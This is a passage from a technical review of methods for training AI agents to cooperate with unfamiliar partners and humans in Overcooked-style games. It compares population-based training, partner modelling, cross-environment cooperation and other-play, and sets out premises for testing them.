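| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the early copies, the score with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss, but it added nothing when the early copies were already in the pool. Clumsy partners seem to help because they lead the cooperator into situations that skilled partners avoid, which may also partly explain why Carroll and colleagues' human model helped. FCP agents even did better with the human proxy than agents trained with a human model.

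The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and, after every two games, reported which partner they preferred. Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups on average (p < .001 against every other type of agent) and did at least as well as the others in each kitchen. Participants also preferred FCP to every other type (p < .05). They preferred agents trained with a human model to agents from a jointly trained population (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries, so deliveries don't measure everything that people value in a partner.

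The recordings suggest some reasons for FCP's success. People often stood still, which agents trained only with skilled partners rarely encounter. FCP agents moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests they got stuck less often. Where there were two cooking pots, FCP agents used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The comparison with human data was undemanding because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the practice partner. Their study shows that a varied artificial pool can beat a small amount of human data, but not how it would compare with a larger amount.

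### What counts as a different partner

Training from different seeds does not guarantee different strategies, so later researchers tried to create variety deliberately. They have defined variety in several ways.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward a population for being unpredictable as a group. Their method, MEP, averages the policies of all $n$ members to obtain a mean policy $\bar{\pi}$. Each member trains by self-play, and at each step it earns

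$$R(s_t, a_t, b_t) + \lambda H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The entropy is low if all the members would do the same thing in a given state, and highest if the mean policy makes every action equally likely. The cooperator then practises most often with the partners it finds hardest. In tests with models of human players, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that MEP averaged about 110 points in Counter Circuit, compared with 94 for FCP. The two methods were about equal in Coordination Ring.

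However, partners can take different actions without having different strategies. Two cooks might take different routes to the onions and still both leave all the serving to someone else. To find incompatible conventions instead, CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced in 2023, trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the pool. If the pool contains a cook who circles clockwise, this training favours a new cook who circles anticlockwise.

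The objective also rewards sabotage, because a partner can do badly with others by detecting that it is not playing with its copy and then ruining the game. CoMeDi discourages this with mixed play, in which a game begins with another partner and continues with the copy. An agent that leaves the kitchen in a bad state in the first part then scores worse in the second.

This safeguard can exclude useful partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CoMeDi in a kitchen that offers both onion and tomato soup. An onion cook and a tomato cook working together can spoil a soup beyond recovery, so CoMeDi tended not to keep both in its pool. Its cooperators never learned to use tomatoes and did poorly with people, although participants in the same study rated CoMeDi highly in Counter Circuit.

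Yu and colleagues found a similar bias in FCP. In one of their kitchens the tomatoes are far away, so tomato soup takes longer to make, and every partner in the FCP pool cooked only onions. When a person fetched tomatoes, the FCP agent added onions to the same pot and produced a worthless soup. Yu and colleagues argue that people often have preferences that differ from the official score, and that partners trained only to maximize the score will not represent those preferences.

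Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each practice partner a private reward:

$$R_w(s, a, b) = w \cdot \phi(s, a, b)$$

The vector $\phi$ records events, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and the random weights $w$ determine how much each event rewards or penalizes the partner. The partner trains with a companion that pursues the official score. HSP then keeps the partners whose behaviour differs most and fills half of the pool with MEP partners. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the HSP agent scored 278 points, while agents trained with three other kinds of pool scored between 16 and 23.

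Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, also tested the agents. They first played freely and ranked their partners, clearly preferring HSP, and then tried to score as highly as possible. The methods scored about equally in the two simplest kitchens, but HSP did significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, HSP averaged 383 points, against 317 to 324 for the other methods. These figures are rough because each kitchen had only about a dozen volunteers.

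Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed policy has a private reward that can account for it. The proof does not cover people who adapt to their partner, and a designer still has to choose which events to include. If the designer includes no event for crowding, the pool will not contain a partner who dislikes being crowded.

### Generating partners from recorded play

The methods above all produce a limited set of partners, whereas Liang and colleagues' GAMMA learns a continuous range of them. It trains on recorded games between people or between artificial agents. One neural network, the encoder, summarizes a player's behaviour as a short list of numbers, $z$. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard bell curve. The designer can then draw a new $z$ from this curve and use the decoder with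 that $z$ as a new partner, whose style may lie between those of the recorded players.

The designer can also steer GAMMA towards human behaviour with a small number of human games. The encoder converts these games into values of $z$, and the designer draws new partners from a bell curve centred on the average of those values. This is equivalent to calibrating a simulator on a real robot.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, who played in Counter Circuit and in the kitchen with two kinds of soup. In the two-soup kitchen, agents trained directly with a MEP pool scored 64, and agents trained with a generative model of that pool scored 88. The version centred on human data did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the two-soup kitchen.

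The study also qualifies Strouse and colleagues' result. In the more complex kitchen, an agent trained with a simple model of human play did better than agents trained directly with any of the three artificial pools. When a kitchen allows more strategies, artificial pools may cover less of what people do. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Liang and colleagues had somewhat more human data (20 to 50 games) and describe an FCP pool built from eight agents instead of 32.

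Generative models still depend on the behaviour they learn from. When Liang and colleagues trained one on games from CoMeDi's pool, the resulting cooperator never learned to make tomato soup either.

### Searching for partners that expose a weakness

An agent can score well on average across its partners and still fail to work with some of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call this cooperative incompatibility. Their method, COLE, repeatedly trains new strategies, emphasizing partners that existing strategies work with poorly. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred COLE's agents to those of earlier methods on several measures.

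Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, go further and train new partners to expose the cooperator's current weaknesses. They measure a weakness by cooperative regret, the gap between what the best possible teammate would score with a partner and what the cooperator scores with it:

$$CR(\pi_C, \pi_p) = S\big(\pi_p, BR(\pi_p), m_0\big) - S(\pi_p, \pi_C, m_0)$$

Here $BR(\pi_p)$ is the best response to the partner. If the best response would serve ten soups and the cooperator serves three, the regret is seven soups. If the partner is so unhelpful that even the best response would serve only three, the regret is zero, so regret does not penalize the cooperator for the partner's faults.

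ROTATE alternates between training a partner and training the cooperator. It trains a partner with whom the current cooperator has high regret and adds that partner to a store. Then it trains the cooperator with partners drawn evenly from the store, so that the cooperator does not forget the earlier ones. Ideally, the cooperator would have no regret with any competent partner, but such an agent may not exist. For example, if two agents must grab different objects at the same instant, the cooperator can't predict which object a new partner will choose, so it must sometimes fail.

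Regret also creates an incentive for sabotage. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that works well in a narrow kitchen but shuts down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A perfect partner keeps its distance, but any other partner eventually gets too close and can then do nothing to rescue the game, so the robot causes high regret while teaching the cooperator very little.

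ROTATE therefore calculates regret from situations throughout the game and also rewards a partner if some teammate could still do well with it from those situations. In a small test game with an explicit sabotage move, partners trained on the simpler form of regret chose that move almost every time in more than a third of the 341 states, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

ROTATE had the best average with unfamiliar partners in four of the five standard kitchens and in a foraging game. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. All the test partners were artificial, although some tests used a human proxy.

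Wang and colleagues point out that methods that generate environments usually avoid the sabotage problem because they choose only the starting state, not the rules. A generated kitchen may be impossible to cook in, but it will not stop working when a different cook arrives.

### Describing partners in words

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create partners that a person would recognize as different. A model first writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who focuses on getting onions into the pot, and then selects the best. The system then turns each selected description into a short program. A model that can interpret images watches the program play and checks whether it matches the description, and the system revises the program if it does not.

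The PopGen agents had the highest average scores in four cooperative tasks, including Overcooked, although their lead over CoMeDi in two of them was within the variation between runs. In Overcooked, they also took on whichever tasks their partner neglected, whereas agents trained with FCP never put an onion in a pot during the tests, because the partners in their training pool had nearly always done that job.

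With the least compatible of the four test partners in Overcooked, PopGen agents averaged 31 points, CoMeDi agents 11 and FCP agents zero. But PopGen's scores had a standard deviation of 45 over five runs, so some of its agents also scored almost nothing.

With one or two distinct partners in the pool, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. Adding a third sharply improved performance with the worst partner, and the measured variety of the pool barely increased beyond four. A few well-chosen partners may have helped this much partly because the test used only a handful of scripted partners in one kitchen. Teiletche and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

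### The cost of a pool for every kitchen

Most of these methods need a new pool for each kitchen. Yan, Guo and colleagues report in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) that training an MEP agent for one kitchen can take more than 15 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with less than an hour for a self-play agent. At that rate, training MEP agents for 100 kitchens would take about two months of continuous computing. PopGen's programs need less computing to run, but they still have to suit the task.

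Varying the partner is resource-intensive, which is one reason to vary the kitchen instead. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes cross-environment training as replacing partner diversity with environment diversity. Zhang and colleagues combine the two by training a single population across many kitchens.

A larger pool of training partners can also make it harder to learn to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses a point for a wrong guess, and can decline to guess. Each Alice uses her own code, but Bob learns the true number after every round, so over 16 rounds he can work the code out. When a single Bob trained with more and more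 Alices, he stopped adapting to their codes and settled on one general-purpose way of playing.

### Choosing among known types

Partner modelling addresses this problem by making the identification of the partner a separate task. In the oldest version, the agent has a list of partner types and calculates how likely each one is. If $q_t(k)$ is its belief at step $t$ that the partner is of type $k$, and $\pi_k$ is that type's policy, then after seeing the partner take action $a_t$ it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

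$$q_{t+1}(k) \propto q_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A well-known example is PLASTIC, by Barrett, Stone and colleagues, which keeps a library of teammates it has met before. For each, it stores either a model of the teammate's behaviour or a policy that works well with them. As it plays with someone new, it gives more weight to the past teammates whose behaviour matches, and acts accordingly. It uses a gentler update than Bayes' rule, so one odd action does not rule out a past teammate.

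The approach works quickly if the new partner resembles someone on the list. Suppose an agent in the narrow corridor knows two types of partner, one that prefers clockwise and one that prefers counterclockwise, and each takes its preferred direction on nine trips out of ten. If the agent initially considers both types equally likely and then sees two clockwise trips, the odds that its partner prefers clockwise become 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

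But a person may have no preference, like the people Carroll and colleagues observed. If someone chooses a direction at random, one direction will soon be two trips ahead by chance. The agent will then be 99% sure of a habit that does not exist, and its next prediction will be right only half the time. Adding a third type for people with no preference would solve this problem, but only if the designer had anticipated them. Liang and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that require a predefined set of partners.

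Ni and colleagues build their list of types automatically. They train ten partners with randomly altered rewards and measure how similar any two of them, $A$ and $B$, are by how well they work together:

$$\frac{S(A,B) + S(B,A)}{S(A,A) + S(B,B)}$$

The formula omits the kitchen because it is the same throughout. A value near 1 means the two are interchangeable, and a value near 0 means they can't cooperate. An algorithm sorts the partners into groups of compatible players, and the researchers train a specialist cooperator for each group.

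They also train networks to predict what a partner intends to do next, such as fetch an onion or serve a soup, with one network for each group and one for all the groups together. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network agrees best with the general one and uses that group's specialist. It has no evidence when the game begins, so it starts with a random specialist.

This agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, it also gained more than the single best response did as the number of training partners increased from 5 to 75. However, the test partners had trained with randomly altered rewards, just like the training partners. The experiment shows that the agent can recognize new partners of a familiar kind, which is easier than working with people.

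### Predicting the next action

Yan and colleagues avoid both the pool and the list of types. Their method, E3T, starts from the same idea as MEP, that practice partners should be both competent and varied. A copy of the cooperator is competent, and a policy that chooses actions at random is as varied as possible, so E3T mixes the two:

$$\pi_p = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_C + \varepsilon\,\pi_r$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the random policy and $\varepsilon$ is its share of the mixture. The partner improves along with the cooperator, and training does not require a separate first stage.

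The second part of E3T is a network that predicts the partner's next action. It takes the most recent states and partner actions and estimates the probability of each action the partner might take next. It learns by comparing these estimates with what the partner does. The cooperator chooses its action based on the current state and the prediction.

Yan and colleagues prove that better predictions reduce the possible loss. If the predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\delta$ (in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any group of actions), the cooperator loses at most

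$$\frac{2\gamma\delta\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is $19{,}800\,\delta\alpha$, while the highest possible total score is only $100\alpha$. The guarantee therefore means something only if the prediction error stays below about half a percent, which is unrealistic for human partners. The case for E3T rests on its test results.

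Those results are good for a method that needs so little training. With artificial partners in five kitchens, E3T did as well as or better than the population methods, which need much more training. In a later comparison in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T outperformed every method except the one that the paper introduces.

E3T has two apparent weaknesses. First, the practice partner's random mistakes create unfamiliar situations but don't give it a different convention. If the cooperator prefers to walk clockwise, its partner usually does too. Second, the prediction network needs to see what the partner is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had to adapt E3T for a test in which the partner could move out of view, by marking the unseen actions as unknown.

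### Acting to learn about the partner

An agent can also act to find out who its partner is. PACE gives the agent an extra reward for actions that help it identify its partner. For instance, a cook might leave an onion on the counter to see whether the other cook picks it up.

Such experiments take time. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that PACE scored about the same as a simple best response to a population, because it could not identify its partner quickly enough within a single game. The paper proposes a rival method, but its result agrees with the theory of domain randomization, in which the time spent identifying the environment matters less as the task gets longer. PACE might do better in repeated games with the same person. The method in *PECAN* (2023) has an easier task, which is to identify only how skilled the partner is.

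### When partner models emerge by themselves

An agent with a memory may learn to model its partner even if nobody designs it to. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated when this happens in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained agents in Overcooked with some partners that were quick at preparing ingredients but slow at serving, and others that were the reverse. The agent could tell its partner which job to do. It earned rewards only for soup, and nothing in its design required it to predict or identify its partner.

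The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the classifiers did no better than chance, but they became more accurate as the game went on, including with partners whose speeds had not occurred in training. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and the rate of soup production recovered.

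By removing features of the set-up one at a time, Mon-Williams and colleagues identified three conditions for a strong partner model.

- The agent must train with varied partners. The memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner contained less information about speed.
- It must have a memory. An agent that responded only to the current state performed worse.
- It must be able to use the information. An agent that trained with all the partners but could not assign jobs stored the least information of all, even less than the agent with a single training partner.

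The title's "only" is a little strong, because the classifiers improved during the game in every version with a memory. But the third condition fits the robotics evidence. The memory of OpenAI's robot hand held much more information about the cube's size than about its mass, and the mass probably mattered less.

The experiment was also easier than working with a person, because people do not switch jobs at the press of a button and these partners differed in speed but not in convention. Still, it suggests that a pool of partners is most useful when telling them apart affects the score. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*. They built a population with more varied behaviour than any earlier one in Overcooked, but found that a population helps more when it encourages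 the cooperator to infer its partner's intentions than when it is only diverse.

### Where the comparison with robotics breaks down

Population-based training corresponds to domain randomization, and partner modelling to system identification. As in robotics, the two work well together. An FCP agent with a memory can learn about its partner just as Peng and colleagues' robot arm could learn about the puck. Chen and colleagues' theory would also apply, with partners in place of simulated worlds, if people behaved like fixed partners from the pool and the agent could always recover from its mistakes.

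One difference between partners and environments is that partners have no adjustable settings. An engineer can double the range of friction and know what lies between the limits, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways in which people differ. Researchers have therefore tried to vary partners using random seeds, entropy, incompatibility, preferences and written descriptions. The lack of a list also makes it harder to widen the range of partners gradually, because it is unclear what a slightly wider range would be.

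Measurements of people are also less useful than measurements of robots. Once engineers have calibrated a simulator to a robot arm, they can expect the arm to behave much the same the next day. Data from one group of people may be of little use in predicting how the next person to enter the kitchen will behave. GAMMA comes closest to calibration, but it centres its partners on an average of human players, and the next person may be far from that average.

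The most important difference is that people respond to the agent. A table's friction stays the same however the robot pushes, but participants in Carroll and colleagues' study learned to keep out of the way of self-play agents. If the partner is learning too, the formula for $T_{\pi_p}$ no longer describes a fixed environment. The partner's adaptation can help, because the person may make up for the agent's mistakes, but it can also cause new ones, as when two people meeting in a corridor step to the same side. The frozen partners in a pool aren't trained to adjust to a newcomer, so a cooperator that trains with them gets little practice with a partner who is adapting to it.

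## Why varying the environment might help with new partners

Jha and colleagues call their version of environment randomization cross-environment cooperation (CEC). One agent plays both cooks, as in ordinary self-play, but every episode takes place in a newly drawn layout. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the distribution of layouts, training looks for the policy with the best average score:

$$\max_{\pi_C}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi_C, \pi_C, m)\big]$$

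When the environment varies, the agent still practises only with its copy, so it is surprising that this might help it with strangers. The argument that it would help has four premises.

1. In one fixed layout, an agent can memorize a sequence of moves that suits its copy.
2. Across many layouts, memorized sequences fail, so the agent must learn the structure of the task and react to where its partner is.
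3. Agents from independent training runs therefore learn compatible rules.
4. Human behaviour is compatible with those rules too.

Jha and colleagues argue directly for something close to premises 1 and 2. They also suggest, more loosely, that CEC agents learn general norms of cooperation that work with other partners, including people. The argument holds only if all four premises are at least roughly true. If premise 4 is false, for example, CEC agents might work well with one another and still be poor partners for people.

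### The Dual Destination game

Jha and colleagues introduce the idea with a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid without walls. One green square is above them and another is below, both equally far from each agent. At every step, an agent can move one square or stay still. The pair loses 1 point per step and earns 3 points for each step on which the agents occupy different green squares.

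The game has two equally good solutions: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. An ideal partner, which Jha and colleagues call an oracle, would respond perfectly to either. In a game of 100 steps, it would spend three steps at a cost of 1 point each and then gain $3 - 1 = 2$ points on each of the other 97. Since 2 points on every step would make 200, the oracle's normalized score is

$$\frac{97 \times 2 - 3}{200} = \frac{191}{200} = 0.955$$

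Self-play finds one of the two solutions and keeps to it. Suppose that in one training run red learns to go up and blue down, while in another they learn the opposite. Each pair scores 0.955. If red from the first run plays with blue from the second, both go up. If neither adapts, they incur the step penalty 100 times and earn nothing, for a normalized score of $-100/200 = -0.5$. If each solution is equally likely, half of all cross-play pairs match, and the average score is $(0.955 - 0.5)/2$, or about 0.23. Treutlein and colleagues give a similar example in which robots learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time.

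Training with a varied population can solve the problem in this grid. An agent that has met both kinds of partner can learn to go up if its partner goes down, and vice versa. But this rule may be useless if the green squares move a few cells, because the agent has trained only on the original layout. For CEC, Jha and colleagues placed the agents and green squares at random in each episode and kept the standard grid out of training. The resulting agents still came within about 2.5% of the oracle's score when paired with unfamiliar partners in that grid.

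### Memorized moves

According to Jha and colleagues, agents trained in a single kitchen learn low-level sequences, such as moving to the third cell from the left and interacting, instead of learning that they should cook onions and deliver them. This would explain why such agents fail completely when the kitchen changes.

Memorizing positions causes trouble with new partners only where the layout allows several incompatible solutions, as Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit do. If there were only one good way to do the job, an agent could rely entirely on memorized positions and still work well with a stranger. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves.

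Separate training runs may happen to memorize the same solution. Teiletche and colleagues trained pairs of agents by self-play to meet at one of four landmarks, in five experiments with four seeds each. In one experiment, all four pairs settled on the western landmark, and the pairs covered all four landmarks in only one experiment. Agents that all go west would have excellent scores in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, without having learned anything about cooperating with strangers.

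### Following a plan or watching the partner

When the layout changes every episode, a cell that was open in one episode may be a wall in the next, so the agent has to recognize pots and onions wherever they are. This makes the first half of premise 2 hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that the agent must also react to its partner, as the second half claims.

Both copies see the whole kitchen and have the same policy, so in principle each could work out the same plan from the starting layout and carry out its half without watching the other. These agents would do well with a copy in every new kitchen but fail with anyone who departed from the plan, and the CEC objective does not penalize that failure.

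There are two practical reasons to expect better. Agents choose some actions at random during training, so even a copy of the agent sometimes acts unexpectedly, and an agent that watches its partner can recover. A reactive rule, such as using whichever pot is free, is also probably easier for a neural network to learn than a complete plan for every possible kitchen. But both reasons depend on how training happens to work, and neither guarantees that the agent will react to its partner.

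An experiment on memory gives the premise weak support. Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents in Dual Destination with and without a recurrent memory. Those with a memory reached the maximum score within 300 million steps, while those without one never achieved a positive score. Since both agents can see the entire grid, they don't need a memory to find the green squares. The agents with a memory may have used it to track what the partner was doing, but it may also have helped them follow a plan or made training more stable.

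Some evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer a partner's skill level from their agents' internal states. This worked for an agent trained with varied partners, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on, but they did not find the same pattern in a CEC agent. However, an agent can respond to where its partner is standing without estimating the partner's skill.

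### When independent runs learn the same rule

Varied layouts can lead independent runs to the same choices because most layouts make one solution better than the others. In the standard Dual Destination grid, the two solutions take equally long. In a random grid, red might be 1 step from the upper square and 4 from the lower one, while blue is 3 from the upper and 2 from the lower. Both agents are then in place after 2 steps if red takes the upper square, but after 4 if blue does. Every competent pair will learn to choose the quicker solution, whichever seed it started from.

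An agent that has learned this rule can also use it in the standard grid. Once its partner steps towards the upper square, the quicker solution is to leave that square to the partner and go down. If both agents step up at the same moment, the tie remains until one of them changes course by chance. Treutlein and colleagues describe a similar, older method in which agents choose at random among equally good actions until they happen to coordinate.

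This argument fails if a convention works equally well in every layout. In a hypothetical game, two agents must meet at one of two goals, which appear in random places in each episode. The pair scores 1 if both are at the same goal when time runs out and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for speed. Agents from one training run learn to go to the northern goal, while those from another learn to go to the western one. Each rule succeeds in every layout when an agent plays with a copy of itself, including layouts not used in training.

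When an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they meet in the half of layouts where the northern goal is also the western one. (This ignores layouts where the goals share a row or column.) In the other half, they wait at different goals. If neither adapts, their average score is 0.5, no better than if one of them had chosen a goal at random.

Adding layouts doesn't help separate training runs settle on the same convention. Any rule that assigns a meeting place to each layout gets a perfect score in self-play, and with two goals in each of $L$ layouts there are $2^L$ such rules, or 1,024 for ten layouts. Even if networks learn only the simplest rules, as hoped, two runs may learn different ones, because "north" is no simpler than "west".

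Rotating the layouts doesn't help either. Jha and colleagues rotate about half of their training kitchens by 90 degrees, but both agents see the same rotated kitchen, so they still agree on which way is up. A clockwise route around a counter also stays clockwise after the rotation.

A penalty for each step would weaken the example by giving the agents a reason to choose the goal they could both reach sooner. That reason may be too slight to matter if saving a few steps adds little to the score. In a meeting game of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that CEC agents did worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of coloured squares to Dual Destination, which doubled the number of equally good solutions, their agents' score fell by more than half.

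Conventions also survive in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents separately across many kitchens and compared their behaviour in Coordination Ring. When an agent stood in the bottom left corner with an onion, some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, although these agents might still give way to a partner coming towards them. Varied layouts remove conventions that work badly in some layouts, but not those that work equally well in all of them.

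### Other-play: relabelling the game for each agent

Other-play, a method for zero-shot coordination, deals with arbitrary conventions directly. Hu and colleagues, who proposed it, describe it as "a very specific kind of asymmetric domain randomization". It randomizes the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations without changing the rules or rewards. For example, if a robot's goal is in the middle of an empty room, mirroring the room from left to right leaves the task the same, provided the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped.

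If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, other-play looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[S(\pi, \phi(\pi), m_0)\big]$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy applied to a relabelled game. In practice, each agent receives its own random relabelling in every episode. In CEC, by contrast, the kitchen changes but both agents see it in the same way.

The game with ten levers, nine of which pay 1 point and one 0.9, shows what this does. The nine equal levers can be relabelled in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways without changing the game. Suppose the policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls one of the nine. The random relabelling makes the partner equally likely to choose any of the nine, so if both players avoid the 0.9 lever, they match one time in nine. The expected score is

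$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

This is about 0.11 when $q = 0$, 0.9 when $q = 1$, and below 0.9 in between. If all ten levers paid 1 point, even other-play could do no better than 0.1, because the levers would be indistinguishable.

The same method would remove the compass conventions from the meeting game. If one agent's map is flipped north to south, the rule "go to the northern goal" sends the two agents to different goals. If each training episode had an even chance of such a flip, the rule would succeed only half the time. A rule that ignores the compass, such as going to the goal nearer the centre of the grid, would still work.

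Other-play therefore randomizes over the symmetries that make a convention arbitrary, but the designer has to know those symmetries. Hu and colleagues supplied them by hand for Hanabi, where the card colours are interchangeable. Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding all the symmetries of a game is in general as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two networks are identical except for their labels. Many kitchens also have no exact symmetry. A single stack of plates on the left breaks the mirror symmetry, even if cooks can still circle the counter equally well in either direction.

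In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) train several self-play agents, then search for transformations that turn one high-scoring policy into another, even if these would change the rules of the game. Agents then use the learned transformations in place of known symmetries. In Hanabi, the average cross-play score was 4.0 for self-play, 8.6 for other-play with all 120 permutations of the colours, and 21.6 with 11 learned transformations. All three kinds of agent scored about 24 with their copies. The results were less encouraging in one OvercookedV2 kitchen, where the average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but the score with a copy fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents did much worse with their copies.

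Some ties also remain when all the symmetries are known. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. In each round, they gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. They can only guess in the first round, so their expected score is 0. If they match, which happens half the time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Both strategies have an expected total of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, so other-play can't choose between them. If one player repeats and the other switches, the expected total is $-0.5$. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simple strategies could favour repeating, and premise 3 relies on the same hope.

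Agents can also break such ties by reacting to their partner during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds this ability to other-play, which can otherwise leave agents with no signal to coordinate on. Its agents observe what their partner is attending to and settle on a shared choice. Similarly, an agent in the meeting game could switch from the northern goal to the western one when it sees its partner heading there, as long as the partner doesn't change course at the same time. Premise 3 can therefore be false without much harm if premise 2 is true and agents do watch each other.

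### Conventions that people learn from one another

People may follow conventions that an agent could never discover by practising with a copy of itself. Treutlein and colleagues mention choosing which side of the street to use and finding a friend in New York without having agreed on a meeting place. People solve both problems with knowledge from outside the task, which an agent would not gain by training on any number of random grids.

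Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how far human conventions in Hanabi differ from those of artificial agents. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would be a mistake if the player relied only on the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, then compared this with how often players did make mistakes. Players who err less often than predicted are probably reading more into the hints than the literal content.

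The agents were trained in levels, using a method called off-belief learning. Agents at level 1 read hints only literally, and those at each later level can read more into a partner's behaviour than those at the level before. The error rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than predicted at level 1 and 21.7 points lower at level 5. For human players, it was 26.2 points lower than predicted in 425 games from an online platform.

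Much of what the people did also appeared in the agents' play. The main exception was a type of hint that points to a card other than the ones it describes. After a colour hint of this kind, people made mistakes 61 percentage points less often than predicted, compared with 14 for the level 5 agents. No agents, at any level, learned to use these hints as people do. The level 5 agents still averaged 24.2 points to the people's 18.5, so an agent can play well without sharing human conventions.

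This is a strong objection to premise 4 for games like Hanabi, but a weaker one for Overcooked. The players in the study belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and Fukushima and Puphal caution that these players are not typical in how they play. Hanabi also makes players communicate through hints, whereas both cooks in Overcooked can see everything. The people in Carroll and colleagues' narrow corridor had no fixed direction of travel, so a partner that kept out of their way might have been enough. Premise 4 is most plausible for tasks like Overcooked, in which people improvise and can see what their partner is doing.

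### Why a partner is not like friction

In the robot engineers' objective, the simulator settings come from a distribution that does not depend on the policy. The CEC objective includes the policy twice, once for the agent and once for its partner, so whenever training changes the agent's behavior, the partner's behavior changes in the same way.

This makes a high training score less informative. Two robot policies that work equally well across the whole range of friction should both work on a real table within that range, and they never have to work with each other. Two CEC policies can both have perfect scores and still fail as soon as they are paired, like the agents that go north and west. Widening the range of friction also makes it more likely to include the real table, whereas widening the range of kitchens adds no new partners. At most, the more varied kitchens make the copy behave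 in more varied ways.

Results with people are also harder to interpret because people adapt to the agent during play. Jha and colleagues warn that an agent can score well while behaving in frustrating ways, such as forcing the person to adapt or doing the work without really cooperating. A good score with people is therefore only weak evidence for premise 4.

### How to test the premises

Each premise makes predictions that an experimenter could check separately.

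| Premise | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents memorize moves in a fixed layout | A single-layout agent fails when its partner takes an unusual but equally good route | The agent adjusts to the new route without having practised in other layouts |
| 2. Varied layouts make agents react to their partner | In a new kitchen, a CEC agent changes its plan when the experimenter makes its copy act differently | The agent carries on with the same plan and gets in its copy's way |
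| 3. Independent runs learn compatible rules | The gap between self-play and cross-play closes as the number of training layouts grows | Self-play scores in new layouts are high, but the gap stays the same |
| 4. The rules suit people | People do well with the agent without changing how they normally play | Agents from separate runs cooperate, but people do badly or have to change their habits to suit them |

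Cross-play scores can be high because every run happened to choose the same convention, so experimenters testing premise 3 should also pair CEC agents with agents trained by other methods, as Jha and colleagues did. They also need enough seeds. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, and a small sample can miss a cluster.

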